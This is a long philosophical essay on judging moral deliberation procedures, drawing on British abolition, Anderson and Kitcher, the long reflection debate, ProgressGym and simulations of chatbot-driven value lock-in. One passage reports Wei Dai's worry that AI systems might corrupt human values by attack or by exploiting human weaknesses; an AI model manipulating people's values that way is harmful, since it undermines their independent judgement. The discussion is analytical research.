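An anti-realist thinks that moral claims depend on people's attitudes, or that there are no moral truths at all. If a panel of vegans and a panel of farmers reach different conclusions, she needn't think either panel made a mistake, because they started from different values. She should be more concerned if the same panel would have recommended the opposite had the speakers appeared in a different order. In that case, there is little reason to think either recommendation is what the members' values imply, because their values left the question open and the order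 of speakers determined the answer.

So the order of steps should worry both of them, while differences in starting values worry mainly the realist. The exception is an order that helps people understand. Members who learn how farmers dock tails before they hear arguments about it will probably follow the arguments better. If they reach a different conclusion from members who learned the facts last, the evaluator has some reason to prefer the conclusion of the group that learned the facts first.

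### Agreement as evidence

Agreement between separate runs is evidence for a result only if the groups would have been unlikely to agree on a wrong one. Suppose ten panels consider a yes-or-no question, each has a 60% chance of being right, and both answers seemed equally likely beforehand. If the panels make their mistakes independently and all ten agree, the odds that they are right are (0.6/0.4)¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, a probability of 98%.

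Now suppose there is a 10% chance that something the panels share, such as the briefing or a common upbringing, pushes all ten to the same answer, and that this answer is as likely to be wrong as right. The chance that all ten are right is 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.6¹⁰ = 0.0554, and that all ten are wrong is 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.4¹⁰ = 0.0501. If all ten agree, the probability that they are right is only 53%. Ten independent panels of this quality would hardly ever all agree, so when ten panels do, a shared influence is the more likely explanation.

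Influences other than prejudice can also lead people to agree. In the reflective equilibrium simulations, agreement rose partly because everyone preferred theories with few principles and many implications. That preference is reasonable in physics, but it is much less clear that the moral truth is simple. Institutions can produce agreement too. Baumgaertner and Lassiter give the example of judges, who have to follow earlier rulings. If the tenth court agrees with the first because it had to, its agreement adds no support for the first ruling.

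An evaluator who can do only a few runs should therefore change whatever the groups might have in common, including the organiser, the briefing, the speakers and the agenda, and should recruit some groups whose members start out far apart. If the results still agree, she has ruled out several explanations for the agreement other than good reasons. If they disagree, she won't know which change was responsible, and will need further runs that vary one thing at a time. She would learn more about the export ban from a second Danish panel that had a new organiser and new speakers and took the export question first than from several exact repeats of the original.

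## Testing procedures against the history of moral change

An evaluator can run many Danish panels, but all their members come from one country in one decade, so she can't detect a blind spot that everyone there shares. Past societies had different blind spots, and in some cases nearly everybody now agrees how those societies should have changed. The evaluator can use these cases as a rough test. She picks a change that people now widely judge an improvement, works out which features of the society's procedures brought it about or held it back, and checks whether the procedure she is judging has the same features.

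Some lessons from the history of moral change are easy to draw. From 1836 to 1844, the US House of Representatives automatically set aside petitions against slavery so that its members wouldn't have to debate them. An evaluator can ask whether the organisers of a citizens' panel could do the same with an awkward topic. Most lessons are harder to draw because a society's procedures change at the same time as its economy, religion and wars.

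### British abolition

John Newton, who wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace", captained slave ships until 1754 and had no scruples about it at the time. He published his attack on the slave trade in 1788, when a movement against it was already under way. Elizabeth Anderson, who defends Dewey's view of democracy as a kind of experiment, opens her lecture *Social Movements, Experiments in Living, and Moral Progress* (2014) with Newton's life, according to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*. She asks how a whole society came to change its mind as Newton did. Parliament abolished the British slave trade in 1807 and in 1833 passed a law to end slavery in most of the empire.

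Anderson begins with who was doing the reasoning. People with power over others make the rules, and they usually have the time and standing to debate whether those rules are just. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics' podcast interview *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), she gives the example of Condorcet. He wanted women to have equal rights immediately, because denying them was a violation. He also thought slavery violated people's rights, yet he proposed a gradual emancipation that would have kept most people born into slavery at the time enslaved for decades. He feared that freeing everyone at once would ruin the economy and the slaveholders.

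Anderson takes this difference as a sign of bias. Condorcet might have replied that emancipation was more disruptive than votes for women, but the enslaved people who would have suffered from the delay had no part in his calculation.

Better arguments did little to correct such biases, at least in the United States. According to Anderson's *Moral bias and corrective practices* (2015), appeals to the Golden Rule were largely ineffective there. Slaveholders replied that the rule told a master to treat his slaves as he would reasonably want to be treated in their position, which they took to mean kindly. They also filled volumes with claims that enslaved people were happier than wage workers in the North. Against this, Anderson cites evidence that reflection on the Golden Rule could not have supplied. A steady stream of people escaped north, while no stream of free workers went south and asked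 to be enslaved.

Anderson uses "contention" for the practices by which people make claims against a rule and disrupt its normal operation. In Britain, these included petitions, boycotts and revolts. Petitions showed parliament how many people objected. By the 1830s, about a fifth of the population over 15 had signed one, though most of them couldn't vote. Boycotters had to do more than sign their names, and Cambridge Papers' *The abolition of the slave trade* reports that up to 400,000 Britons gave up rum and sugar from slave plantations.

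The revolts made it difficult for planters to keep telling London that enslaved workers were content. After Christmas 1831, enslaved people in Jamaica, led by the Baptist deacon Samuel Sharpe, refused to work without wages. The strike became a revolt that tens of thousands joined, and the colonial authorities executed more than 300 people. The University of South Wales' *Cardinal Newman* says that resistance in the Caribbean convinced legislators that slavery was no longer sustainable.

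A legislator who thinks that slavery has become too dangerous hasn't necessarily learned that it is wrong. Anderson can treat resistance as moral evidence because she is a contractualist, meaning she thinks the principles of right and wrong are those that everyone could will together. On that view, people who escape are declaring that they don't accept the rules. But refusal can't settle the question by itself, since prisoners also escape and few people conclude that all imprisonment is wrong. Refusal gives others a reason to find out why people refuse, and enslaved people had much better reasons for refusing than most imprisoned burglars do.

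### Emancipation as an experiment

The 1833 law also tested some predictions about free labor. Planters had said that freed people wouldn't work, and many abolitionists had said that free workers would produce more than slaves. By the 1840s, sugar output had roughly halved in Jamaica but held up in Barbados.

The difference was mainly due to land. Jamaica had spare land, and many freed people left the estates to farm for themselves. Barbados had very little, so most had to keep working for the planters. Someone who measured success by sugar output could conclude that emancipation had failed in Jamaica and succeeded in Barbados, even though freed people had more choice in Jamaica.

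*The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson 2014) argues that trying out new arrangements is more likely to correct moral bias when everyone affected helps to design the trial and interpret its results. Anderson thinks freed people's disputes over the terms of their work were critical in shaping how others understood freedom. But freed people had little say in how emancipation was designed. Parliament paid £20 million in compensation to the owners and nothing to the people they had enslaved, most of whom had to keep working for their former owners as "apprentices" until 1838. A trial of larger pig pens could go wrong in a similar way if success were measured only by the price of pork.

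### Kitcher's three demands

The philosopher Philip Kitcher draws on the same pragmatist tradition but relies more on discussion. In *The Ethical Project* (2011), he argues that ethics began as a way for small groups to live together when their members' sympathy for each other ran out, and that people have been revising it ever since. He holds that people make progress by solving the problems they have, and that this doesn't require a final goal, just as engineers learned to build bridges that collapsed less often without approaching an ideal bridge.

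Peter's objection to Dewey, that people may not agree on what the problem is, applies here too. Many slaveholders thought it was the abolitionists. Kitcher would refer the question to a discussion that meets certain conditions. Kitcher (2021), in *Moral Progress*, studies the abolition of slavery, the expansion of opportunities for women and the growing acceptance of same-sex love, and hopes to make such changes "less chancy and less bloody". He makes three demands on moral discussion:

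- It should be inclusive, so that everyone with a stake in the question is represented.
- It should be informed, so that nobody's position rests on false beliefs about the facts.
- The participants should be mutually engaged, which means that they try to understand each other's perspectives and look for something everyone can tolerate.

Parliament's debates on the slave trade failed the first demand completely, because no enslaved person could sit or vote there. They did better on the second as the campaigner Thomas Clarkson collected evidence about the trade. Whether they met the third is harder to judge from a record of speeches, for the same reasons that respect is hard to code.

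Kitcher and Anderson disagree most about how much a discussion can achieve. Anderson says that talk alone changes little, and that defenders of racial segregation in the American South were happy to let people talk forever because nothing came of it. People who benefit from excluding others have little reason to hold an inclusive discussion. Kitcher describes a better discussion than the ones people had, while Anderson explains how those left out might force others to include them. An evaluator can use both accounts by asking who a procedure leaves out and what those people could do about it.

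Such a test also risks circularity. On one reading, Kitcher holds that a change is progress because the right kind of discussion would produce it. History then can't show that such discussions tend to lead to progress, because they would do so by definition. To test his demands against the past, an evaluator must first identify the improvements in some other way.

### Conditions that widen or narrow moral concern

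How well a procedure works may also depend on the conditions people live in. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue that human moral psychology is flexible. People tend to limit their concern to their own group when they face infectious disease, scarce resources and violent neighbours, but more inclusive moralities can develop and last when people are safe and reasonably prosperous. Leaders can also narrow people's concern by persuading them that harmless outsiders are dangerous.

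British abolition only partly supports the idea that safety and wealth widen moral concern. A conservative backlash against the French Revolution temporarily halted the movement (HistPhil 2023), as we would expect if fear narrows concern. But Parliament abolished the slave trade in 1807, during a war with Napoleon. And in the 18th century, Britain was both one of the richest countries in the world and a leading slave trader. Safety and wealth may make wider concern possible, but they don't guarantee it.

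A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that the book mostly explains one kind of progress, the move from exclusive to inclusive moralities, and assumes that inclusion is usually better. That assumption is easy to accept when the people excluded were slaves, but it helps less when people disagree about whether embryos or pigs should be included. An evaluator can still use the account to check whether fear is influencing a group's judgment. For example, if members watch a film about swine fever arriving from abroad just before they discuss foreign farm workers, fear may affect their conclusions.

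### ProgressGym

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, tried to turn the historical test into one a computer can run. They worry that AI systems trained on present-day opinions will reinforce present-day mistakes, so they want systems that learn how values change. They collected 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022 and divided it by century. For each of the nine centuries, they trained a small and a large language model to stand in for people of the time. They asked a model thousands of moral questions and summarised its answers as 19 numbers, such as the weight it gives to loyalty.

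The benchmark has three tasks. In the first, an AI model receives the answers of each century's stand-in and has to keep up with them as they change. In the second, it receives the same answers but is scored on how closely it resembles later centuries. In the third, the AI model's outputs also help to train the stand-ins, and the score depends on how close the stand-ins come to the values of later centuries.

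Qiu and colleagues compared two strategies for training the AI model. One uses the current century's answers, and the other uses a projection of the trend across centuries. Suppose the stand-in for one century prefers the first of two answers, counted as −1, and the stand-in for the next century prefers the second, counted as +1. Extending a straight line through these points gives +3 for the following century, a strong preference for the second answer. More complicated projections fit a curve through three centuries. The table gives the best score for each strategy.

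| Task | Highest possible score | Training on current answers | Training on projected answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping up | 8 | 7.03 | 6.95 |
| Anticipating | 45 | 31.68 | 31.33 |
| Influencing and being influenced | 45 | 38.65 | 38.96 |

Projection barely changed the best scores and did better on only one task. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory and far from conclusive.

The scores are also hard to interpret. Each is a sum of similarities between two lists of numbers, where 1 means that the lists point in the same direction. If the centuries' lists had a similarity of 0.9 to each other, an AI model that never changed its values would score 8 × 0.9 = 7.2 on the first task, higher than anything in the table. The real lists were very similar on some dimensions, such as the basic moral foundations. Qiu and colleagues concede that their stand-ins can reflect historical trends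 only to a limited extent.

One reason is probably that every stand-in began as Llama 3, which was trained on a great deal of modern text. When asked about God and the king, the 13th-century model answered that "in many monarchies" people consider the king appointed by God, which sounds more like a modern textbook than a medieval person. The modern training text also weakens the second task as a test of foresight, because it may have included information about what came next.

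The texts are also overwhelmingly in English, and enslaved people, most of whom had no chance to learn to write, wrote very few of them. A model trained on them would therefore learn about abolition mainly from the people whose reasoning Anderson considers biased. Qiu and colleagues also accept that new moral concepts seem to be a main cause of progress, and that a model is unlikely to produce them by projecting old answers forward.

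Qiu and Zhonghao He have since studied the feedback between people and AI more directly in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), written with two colleagues. The paper examines whether models that learn from their users and then influence them could reduce the variety of human beliefs. The Martingale Score, which Zhonghao He also worked on, does not need historical texts because it tests whether a reasoner's changes of mind are predictable.

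### Judging the past by the present

ProgressGym makes no assumption about which direction is progress, and rewards an AI model for resembling later centuries. Historians and philosophers who use the test choose their cases more carefully, but they also count the changes people now approve of as improvements. If the slaveholders had won, their descendants might have studied the same period and praised the House of Representatives for refusing to hear antislavery petitions. The outcome wasn't obvious at the time either. *How we Learned that Slavery is Wrong* (Ryrie, 2015) describes how some Protestants attacked slavery more and more forcefully while others defended it more and more idealistically. A forecast made in 1850 by projecting the trend in a proslavery church would have been wrong.

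Some philosophers think the overall pattern of moral change answers this worry. 200 Proof Liberals' *Moral Catastrophes and Progress* (2020) summarises Michael Huemer's argument that the decline of slavery, torture and genocidal war is a sign that people are moving towards objectively correct values. The trend is encouraging, but a similar one would appear if a few powerful countries had happened to adopt these values and spread them. The direction in which people fled is better evidence, because someone in 1850 could have observed it without knowing who would win.

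An evaluator can also apply the test to changes that people now regret. American campaigners against alcohol organised petitions and mass meetings for decades, brought women into politics, and won large enough majorities to amend the constitution in 1919. The country repealed the amendment 14 years later. So a large and determined movement doesn't show that its cause is right. Anderson's account can partly accommodate this case, since she gives special weight to protest by the people who live under a rule, and drinkers protested against Prohibition by continuing to drink. But many campaigners were the wives of drunkards, who had also lived with the consequences of the earlier laws that allowed alcohol.

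Even if everyone agrees that a change was an improvement, its causes may be hard to separate. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown traces the start of the British antislavery campaign in the late 1780s to circumstances created by the American Revolution. Kwame Anthony Appiah credits a change in ideas of honour, a claim discussed in The New York Review of Books. Industrial growth gave influence to people with little stake in slavery. Political crises split the coalition that had defended it, and an 1832 reform changed who could vote. If petitions succeeded only because of these other events, a panel that accepts petitions won't necessarily do any better than one that doesn't.

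More cases would help, but there are few of them. Suppose an evaluator studies three improvements and looks at ten features of the societies involved, each of which is present in half of all societies and made no difference to the improvements. The chance that a given feature appears in all three cases is 1/8, and the chance that at least one of the ten does is 1 − (7/8)¹⁰, or 74%. She would probably mistake a coincidence for a cause. Kitcher's three cases also aren't fully independent, because some early campaigners for women's rights had learned their methods in the antislavery movement.

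She can reduce this risk by holding back a case, a technique borrowed from machine learning. She could draw up her list of features from abolition and the expansion of women's opportunities, and publish it. Historians who haven't seen the list could then describe how several countries debated same-sex relationships, and she could check whether the countries with more of the listed features changed earlier. She should include countries that didn't change at all, because a feature that is just as common there probably explains little.

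### Looking for a wrong that nobody recognises

A procedure designed to catch past mistakes may still miss present ones. In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, Evan Williams (2015) argues that modern Western societies are probably committing a moral catastrophe now, meaning serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many people share responsibility. He first argues that nearly every past society committed one without knowing it, which is similar to MacAskill's argument about utopias.

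His second argument is that a society can go wrong in many ways. It might be mistaken about who matters, what harms them, how to punish, or what it owes to the poor or to future generations. Suppose someone is 95% confident that her society is not catastrophically wrong on each of 15 independent questions. Her confidence that it has avoided all 15 errors should be 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%. If no two of the errors can occur together, as with punishing too harshly and punishing too leniently, the figure falls to 1 − 15 × 0.05 = 25%. If instead many of the errors stem from one false assumption, and so tend to occur together, the figure could be much higher than 46%. The exact figure is therefore unreliable, but it is hard to come up with a realistic list of possible errors for which the risk is negligible.

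Williams addresses his argument to fellow moral realists, but others could accept a weaker version, that their society is probably doing something it would condemn if it were better informed and more consistent.

Caution alone won't solve the problem, because a society can err in opposite directions. Williams wants societies to improve their chances of recognising a wrong and of stopping it once they do. Recognition takes several kinds of knowledge. In his example, a philosopher may know that it is wrong to kill self-aware beings needlessly, a scientist may know that dolphins are self-aware, and an engineer may know how to make a net that spares them. This knowledge helps dolphins only if somebody combines it and the result reaches the fishermen or a legislature that can regulate them. An evaluator can check whether a procedure has a way to combine such knowledge and get it to people who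 can act on it.

Anderson's methods are weakest where the victims can't contend. *Social Movement Lessons From the British Antislavery Movement* (Anthis and Anthis, 2017) applies the history of abolition to campaigns against animal farming, but pigs can't write memoirs or organise a strike. On Williams's figures, if a pig is a hundredth as conscious as a human and the wrongness of killing depends on consciousness, slaughtering 100 million pigs a year is as bad as killing a million people. Other evidence has to replace the missing testimony. Animal scientists have measured how hard pigs will work, pressing a panel with their snouts, to get food or the company of another pig. This is a little like watching which way people flee, although humans still choose what to offer the pigs.

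Where nobody can complain, a procedure also needs another way to prompt a search for problems. Kitcher proposes reviewing existing practices regularly, whether or not anyone has objected. It would also help to keep old objections and revisit them. In 1688, four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, wrote a protest against slavery and took it to their local Quaker meeting. The meeting found the matter too weighty and passed it up, and the yearly meeting set it aside. Philadelphia's Quakers didn't forbid their members to own slaves until 1776, 88 years later, and no rule had required the meeting to reconsider the protest in that time.

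A society that recognises it is doing wrong must also be able to stop. Williams recommends laws that are easy to change and savings to pay for the transition. His example of what to avoid is the Corwin Amendment, which Congress passed in 1861. If the states had ratified it, it would have permanently barred the federal government from abolishing slavery. He prefers sunset clauses, under which a law lapses unless people who have lived under it vote to keep it.

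His more drastic suggestions deserve some suspicion. To speed up intellectual progress, he would consider less privacy, less care for the elderly and dying, and schools that concentrate on the most talented children. He admits that these measures might later need to be reversed. The people who would lose out mostly have little power, so Anderson's question about who is doing the reasoning applies here too. Sunset clauses are also risky, because a law that protects pigs would lapse as easily as one that harms them. A law could instead require parliament to vote again on pig pen sizes by a fixed date, with the old rules staying in force until it does. This would force a review without that risk.

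## Judging procedures meant to run for generations

A ministry can convene a second Danish panel on pigs and compare the results. But a whole society forms its values through its schools, newspapers, parliaments and, lately, chatbots, and an evaluator cannot rerun that procedure to get a control group.

She will also die before the result is known. The people who see it will have grown up inside the procedure, so their approval is weak evidence that it works well, just as panel members' approval is weak evidence that nobody manipulated them. The procedure also changes its own rules, so the ones she approves of in 2026 may be gone by 2060. A society can vote to change who votes, or gradually let chatbots summarise every public debate, and each later change then goes through the altered procedure.

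Someone judging a procedure meant to run for generations can't wait for the outcome, so she has to look for conditions that a society couldn't escape, and for signs that it is approaching one.

### The long reflection

The best-known procedure of this kind is the long reflection, proposed by the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill. Humanity would first bring the risk of destroying itself close to zero, then spend a very long time working out what is valuable before doing anything it couldn't undo. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) includes a passage from a Global Priorities Institute research agenda, which suggests a period of perhaps tens of thousands of years and gives spreading to the stars as an example of a choice to postpone. Other suggested lengths range from centuries to millions of years.

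Ord described his own version in 2026, in the comments on Wei Dai's essay *The Long (Self-)Correction*. He wants the reflection to last thousands of years and to come before anyone builds superintelligence. Meanwhile, people would develop narrower and safer tools, such as programs that prove theorems. He wouldn't give the process a formal structure, because moral thought has advanced for three thousand years without one and a formal process could get stuck. With no lottery, briefing or final vote to inspect, an evaluator could check little except whether anything was about to end the reflection early.

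The economist Robin Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, objects that a long reflection would need a world government with the power to block change. Many small choices add up to changes that nobody can reverse, so to prevent them the government would have to control a great deal, perhaps for centuries. A commenter in the forum thread *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* attributes the dispute to values, because Hanson doesn't especially want the future to be good by present human standards. That may explain his attitude, but someone with ordinary values could also fear a world government.

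Ord calls Hanson's target a straw man. He says that neither he nor MacAskill proposed banning all new technology until people had proved it safe, and that they would delay only radical steps such as superintelligence or settling the galaxy. A body that forbids two or three things is less frightening than one that reviews everything, but the ban would have to hold everywhere for thousands of years. It also wouldn't affect the small choices Hanson has in mind, which people make without any government deciding for them, as they did when they began carrying smartphones.

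In *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, Larks (2022) worries that limits on physical progress would also weaken people's rationality and capacity for moral progress. This could happen if people who build nothing new seldom find out that their theories are wrong. Ord's narrower ban would leave them plenty to build, which answers part of the worry.

Felix Stocker (2020) argues in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* that, to become safe, humanity may have to make some of the choices it meant to postpone. For example, governments might be able to prevent engineered pandemics only by setting up a world authority that watches every laboratory, and they might never manage to abolish it. EA Forum Wiki's *Long reflection* lists space colonisation, global governance and cognitive enhancement among such choices, and suggests that it may not make sense to separate a stage of safety from a stage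 of reflection. Ord accepts that putting safety before reflection is a simplification, though he still thinks people should deal with urgent dangers first. Stocker's objection seems right against a strict sequence, but it doesn't undermine the more modest advice to postpone whichever irreversible choices can wait.

Dai doubts that people can be trusted with the new powers they would acquire. In 2018 he asked how to stop AI systems from corrupting human values, whether through a deliberate attack or by accidentally exploiting human weaknesses. He thinks humanity will be secure only once it has largely corrected its own flaws, while Ord puts security first. Until then, Dai says, the reflection could settle on the wrong views, or people could end it early out of collective overconfidence.

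Ord expects such traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them, and points to the moral progress of the past three thousand years. But nobody in that time faced a machine that could argue with everyone at once and out-persuade champion debaters in 15 minutes. One commenter on Dai's essay thinks much of the progress came from technology, since rich people who can buy machines and services have less use for slaves. If so, a technology that made cruelty profitable could undo some of that progress.

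Even small risks matter over many generations. If each 25-year generation has a 2% chance of falling into a trap, the chance that at least one does so within a thousand years is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%.

### Keeping deliberation apart from competition

Even without a trap, competition can distort what people come to value. Suppose a pig farmer wants to spend ten years thinking about how much a pig's comfort matters, and to give his pigs more room in the meantime. His competitors undercut him and he goes bankrupt. The farmers who didn't stop to think stay in business, and they speak for farmers when parliament debates the question.

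Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed in 2021 that humanity try to separate deliberation from competition, which includes making money, running campaigns, advertising and fighting wars. He thinks competition pushes people to become the kind of people who can win, to hand decisions to whichever AI is available first, and to adopt the ideologies that spread best. A truce would solve this, but it would have to stop both war and any economic development that would give someone an advantage later.

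Under Christiano's alternative, two rivals called Alice and Bob let AI systems compete for them. The systems earn money and keep Alice and Bob safe while they take as long as they like to work out what they want. Afterwards, each tells their systems how to use the gains.

This would require AI systems that do what their owners intend and compete well enough to shield them from the competition. Alice and Bob should also agree on how to treat each other before either knows who will win, because the winner will have less reason to compromise. And they would need protection from each other's persuasion. Christiano has no fully satisfactory answer here, since people use conversation both to learn from each other and to manipulate each other. Alice and Bob could deliberate separately, but then they wouldn't learn from each other and might be hostile when they met again.

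Christiano also concedes that competition normally discourages bad reasoning, because a community that reasons badly loses influence to others. If Alice and Bob keep their wealth however badly they reason, they may spend it on something that nobody likes. Dai replied by suggesting that the habits of argument from the European Enlightenment spread largely because societies with those habits conquered others or grew richer, so the habits might decay without that pressure. Christiano guessed that bad deliberation would lose about a fifth of the future's potential value, and Dai thought it would easily lose more than half. Neither offered a calculation, so the figures mostly reflect how worried each of them was.

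In *Collusion in Restraint of Democracy*, the political scientist Ian Shapiro (2017) defends competition more directly. He argues that democracy depends on parties competing over their programmes, that deliberation undermines this competition, and that rich people with intense preferences can easily hijack deliberative institutions. He and Christiano are partly talking about different contests. An opposition party gains by exposing the government's mistakes, while an advertiser gains by repeating a slogan more often than its rivals. Christiano would also keep some contests, such as states competing to be good places to live. An evaluator can therefore ask whether being right helps people win each contest.

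### Lock-in and drift

Lock-in occurs when values or institutions become very hard to revise, whether or not they are right. In undirected drift, values keep changing, but not in response to anyone's reasons. Dai suspects that standards of argument can drift the way clothing styles do, because people use their beliefs partly to show which group they belong to.

Random drift can change a society's values a great deal over time. Suppose support for some moral view moves five percentage points up or down at random in each generation. After 16 generations, it will typically be about 5 × √16 = 20 points from where it started, even though nobody has learned anything. A society that fears only lock-in might mistake this for open-mindedness. Drift can also end in lock-in if forbidding criticism comes into fashion at some point.

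### The Lock-in Hypothesis

Chatbots could produce lock-in without anyone intending it. People learn from them, and developers train the next version on what those people write. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, modelled this loop, simulated it, and looked for signs of it in real conversations.

In the model, people try to estimate an unknown quantity, such as the percentage of pigs with docked tails that suffer lasting pain. Each person keeps making noisy observations and tells a chatbot what she currently believes. The chatbot combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result to the whole group, and each person combines the report with her own observations. She mistakenly treats the report as independent evidence, although it already reflects her own earlier opinion. As a result, she counts her evidence twice, becomes too confident, and passes the excess confidence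 back to the chatbot.

The outcome depends on how much people and the chatbot trust each other. Let *N* be the number of people plus the chatbot, λ₁ the weight the chatbot gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the chatbot's. The group locks in a false belief if

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

With 100 people and both weights at 0.1, the left side is exactly 1. Lowering both weights to 0.09 makes it 0.81, and everyone eventually reaches the truth because new observations still affect what people believe. If the weights are 0.11 instead, the left side is 1.21, and confidence grows so fast that new observations soon make no difference. Qiu and colleagues ran 15 simulations with the left side at 1.1, and the group settled on a false value in all of them.

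"False" in this result means anything other than exactly right. The earliest observations get the most weight, so a group that starts with good ones could lock in an answer very close to the truth. The more serious problem is that the group can no longer correct whatever error it has. The condition also isn't certain to hold just because a chatbot has millions of users, since Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust a source less as the group behind it grows. The model also assumes there is a true value to find. It can describe how people become too sure about pain in pigs, but it is less clear what it would mean for the way they weigh that pain against eating bacon to be false.

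The researchers then had a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, play 100 people who kept consulting an authority. They told the simulated people that the authority was an expert, though it only summarised the group's own beliefs. The group ended up near one extreme on all four topics, which came from the debating forum r/ChangeMyView. But the researchers also told the simulated people how much to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence from anywhere else, whereas real users can check facts and talk to their friends.

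Qiu and colleagues used real data from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of ChatGPT over about a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages and picked out the 2.5% most concerned with morality, politics or religion. They arranged all the concepts in a tree, with related ones on nearby branches, and counted a set of messages as more diverse if its concepts were further apart.

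They expected diversity to fall over time. It fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5-turbo. They also expected the trend to turn downward whenever a version trained on newer human data replaced an older one. On their main measure, it did so at all three replacements they could study. When they followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six measures of diversity pointed downward after replacements, but only two of these results were statistically significant, and the result for the main measure was not (*p* = 0.07).

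They call this early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. A simple alternative explanation is that each new version was better at certain tasks, so people asked about different things. What people type into a chatbot is also a rough guide to what they value, since someone may ask for help with a school essay on abortion every week without changing her view of it.

### Assistants that remember who people used to be

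A personal assistant could slow moral change even if it never talked to anyone but its owner. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulated a society in which everybody has one. Each person's values are a point *V* in a space with 60 dimensions. Another point, *E*, stands for the values that best suit current conditions, and it moves as conditions change. The assistant has its own model of the person's values, *M*. At each step, both are updated by these rules:

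$$M_{t+1} = M_t + \lambda(V_t - M_t)$$

$$V_{t+1} = V_t + \alpha(M_t - V_t) + w(E_t - V_t) + \text{friends} + \text{noise}$$

The assistant moves its model of the person's values a fraction λ of the way towards her present values. Her values move a fraction α of the way towards the assistant's model and a fraction *w* of the way towards the values that suit the conditions. They also move towards her friends' values and change a little at random.

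The assistant pulls her backwards only because its model is out of date. If *M* always equalled *V*, the term with α would vanish. If conditions change at a steady speed and we ignore friends and noise, she ends up (α + λ)/(λ*w*) steps behind the conditions. The table applies this formula with *w* = 0.05, and its second row uses the researchers' default settings.

| Assistant | α | λ | Steps behind |
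|---|---|---|---|
| No influence | 0 | any | 20 |
| Default | 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 |
| Slow to update its model | 0.1 | 0.02 | 120 |
| Quick to update its model | 0.1 | 0.5 | 24 |

Users in the simulation rely on an assistant as long as its model resembles them. After a sudden change in conditions, the users and the model are out of date in the same way, so the users have no reason to stop relying on the assistant. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. In one run with a very large shock, users under weak influence (α = 0.1) recovered quickly, while those under strong influence (α = 0.5) stayed stuck.

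The effect can spread to institutions if they follow public opinion. Suppose institutions move towards people's average values at the same rate, *w*, as people adapt. By the researchers' formula, society then changes at half the speed that outside conditions would otherwise produce. With the default assistant it changes at a third of that speed, and with the slow one at a seventh.

All this shows only that assistants could slow moral change. The lag follows from the pull the researchers wrote into the second equation, and they didn't measure how large α is for real users, or whether it is above zero. The simulation is useful for showing what to measure, above all how quickly assistants detect that their owners have changed.

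The researchers also assume that people ought to move towards *E*. They concede that this assumption is wrong if, for example, society is abandoning human rights, in which case an assistant that held people to their earlier values might protect them. Nobody in the simulation dies or has children, so the researchers apply it only to changes within a generation.

Their proposed remedy is an assistant that pulls less strongly on its owner's values when those values fall behind present conditions. But then somebody has to tell the assistant which values suit present conditions, which is what people are trying to find out. Tomašev and colleagues also discuss the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, a set of principles meant to guide how its assistant Claude behaves. It describes a trade-off between clear rules, which are predictable and easy to check, and judgement, which can adapt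 to new situations. The researchers think an approach favouring judgement should in principle cope better with change. That is plausible, but outsiders will find it harder to tell whether an assistant's judgement is drifting than whether it broke a rule. In an extension of the model, values set by a developer also pulled different subcultures towards the same centre.

### Signs an evaluator can look for now

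Evaluators can't observe lock-in a century ahead, but they can observe how hard it is to change course today.

One sign is how hard it is to reverse a decision. An evaluator can compare what it takes to make a decision with what it takes to undo it, and should consider both legal obstacles and practical ones. In 1939, 92% of voters in a Danish referendum approved a new constitution, but it failed because they made up only 44.5% of the electorate and the rules required 45%. The Danish parliament could ban the export of live pigs with one vote and lift the ban with another, but many of the farms that closed because of the ban wouldn't reopen.

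She can also track whether dissenting groups survive and whether they can publish, recruit and teach their children. Qiu and colleagues suggest that diversity falls before lock-in is complete. But diversity also falls when people learn something, as when public arguments for slavery disappeared. So she needs to find out whether the dissenters changed their minds or lost the means to be heard.

A third sign is how long a society takes to correct a practice after someone shows it is a mistake. James Lind's 1747 experiment showed that citrus fruit cured scurvy, and the Royal Navy began to issue lemon juice generally in 1795, 48 years later. In the following century the navy switched to lime juice, which is much less effective, and scurvy returned on an Arctic expedition in 1875. So an evaluator should also check whether corrections last.

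Average delays in correcting errors are misleading if they leave out errors that nobody has corrected yet. Suppose a society corrected three known errors after 5, 10 and 15 years, while two others have persisted for 40 and 60 years so far. The average delay for the corrected errors is 10 years, but the median for all five is 15 years, and their average is at least 26.

Control over information is easier to quantify. If four companies each provide a quarter of the assistants that people consult, the sum of their squared shares is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. If one company has 70% and three have 10% each, the sum is 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52, which is about as concentrated as two equal companies. The sum can understate this concentration, because four companies that train their models on the same text may give people nearly the same answers.

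A society that changed its values at random every decade could look good by all of these signs. To detect this kind of drift, an evaluator could repeat a Deliberative Reason Index survey every ten years. If people's policy preferences keep changing while their reasons stay the same or stop fitting those preferences, the changes probably don't come from better reasoning.

### Stable enough to last, open enough to change

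A procedure that people can easily change can also be used to abolish itself. In March 1933, the German parliament passed the Enabling Act by the two-thirds majority that the constitution required for amendments, after the government had arrested or intimidated many of its opponents. The act let Hitler's government make laws without parliament. West Germany's constitution of 1949 therefore forbids any amendment that would remove the protection of human dignity or the basic principles of democracy.

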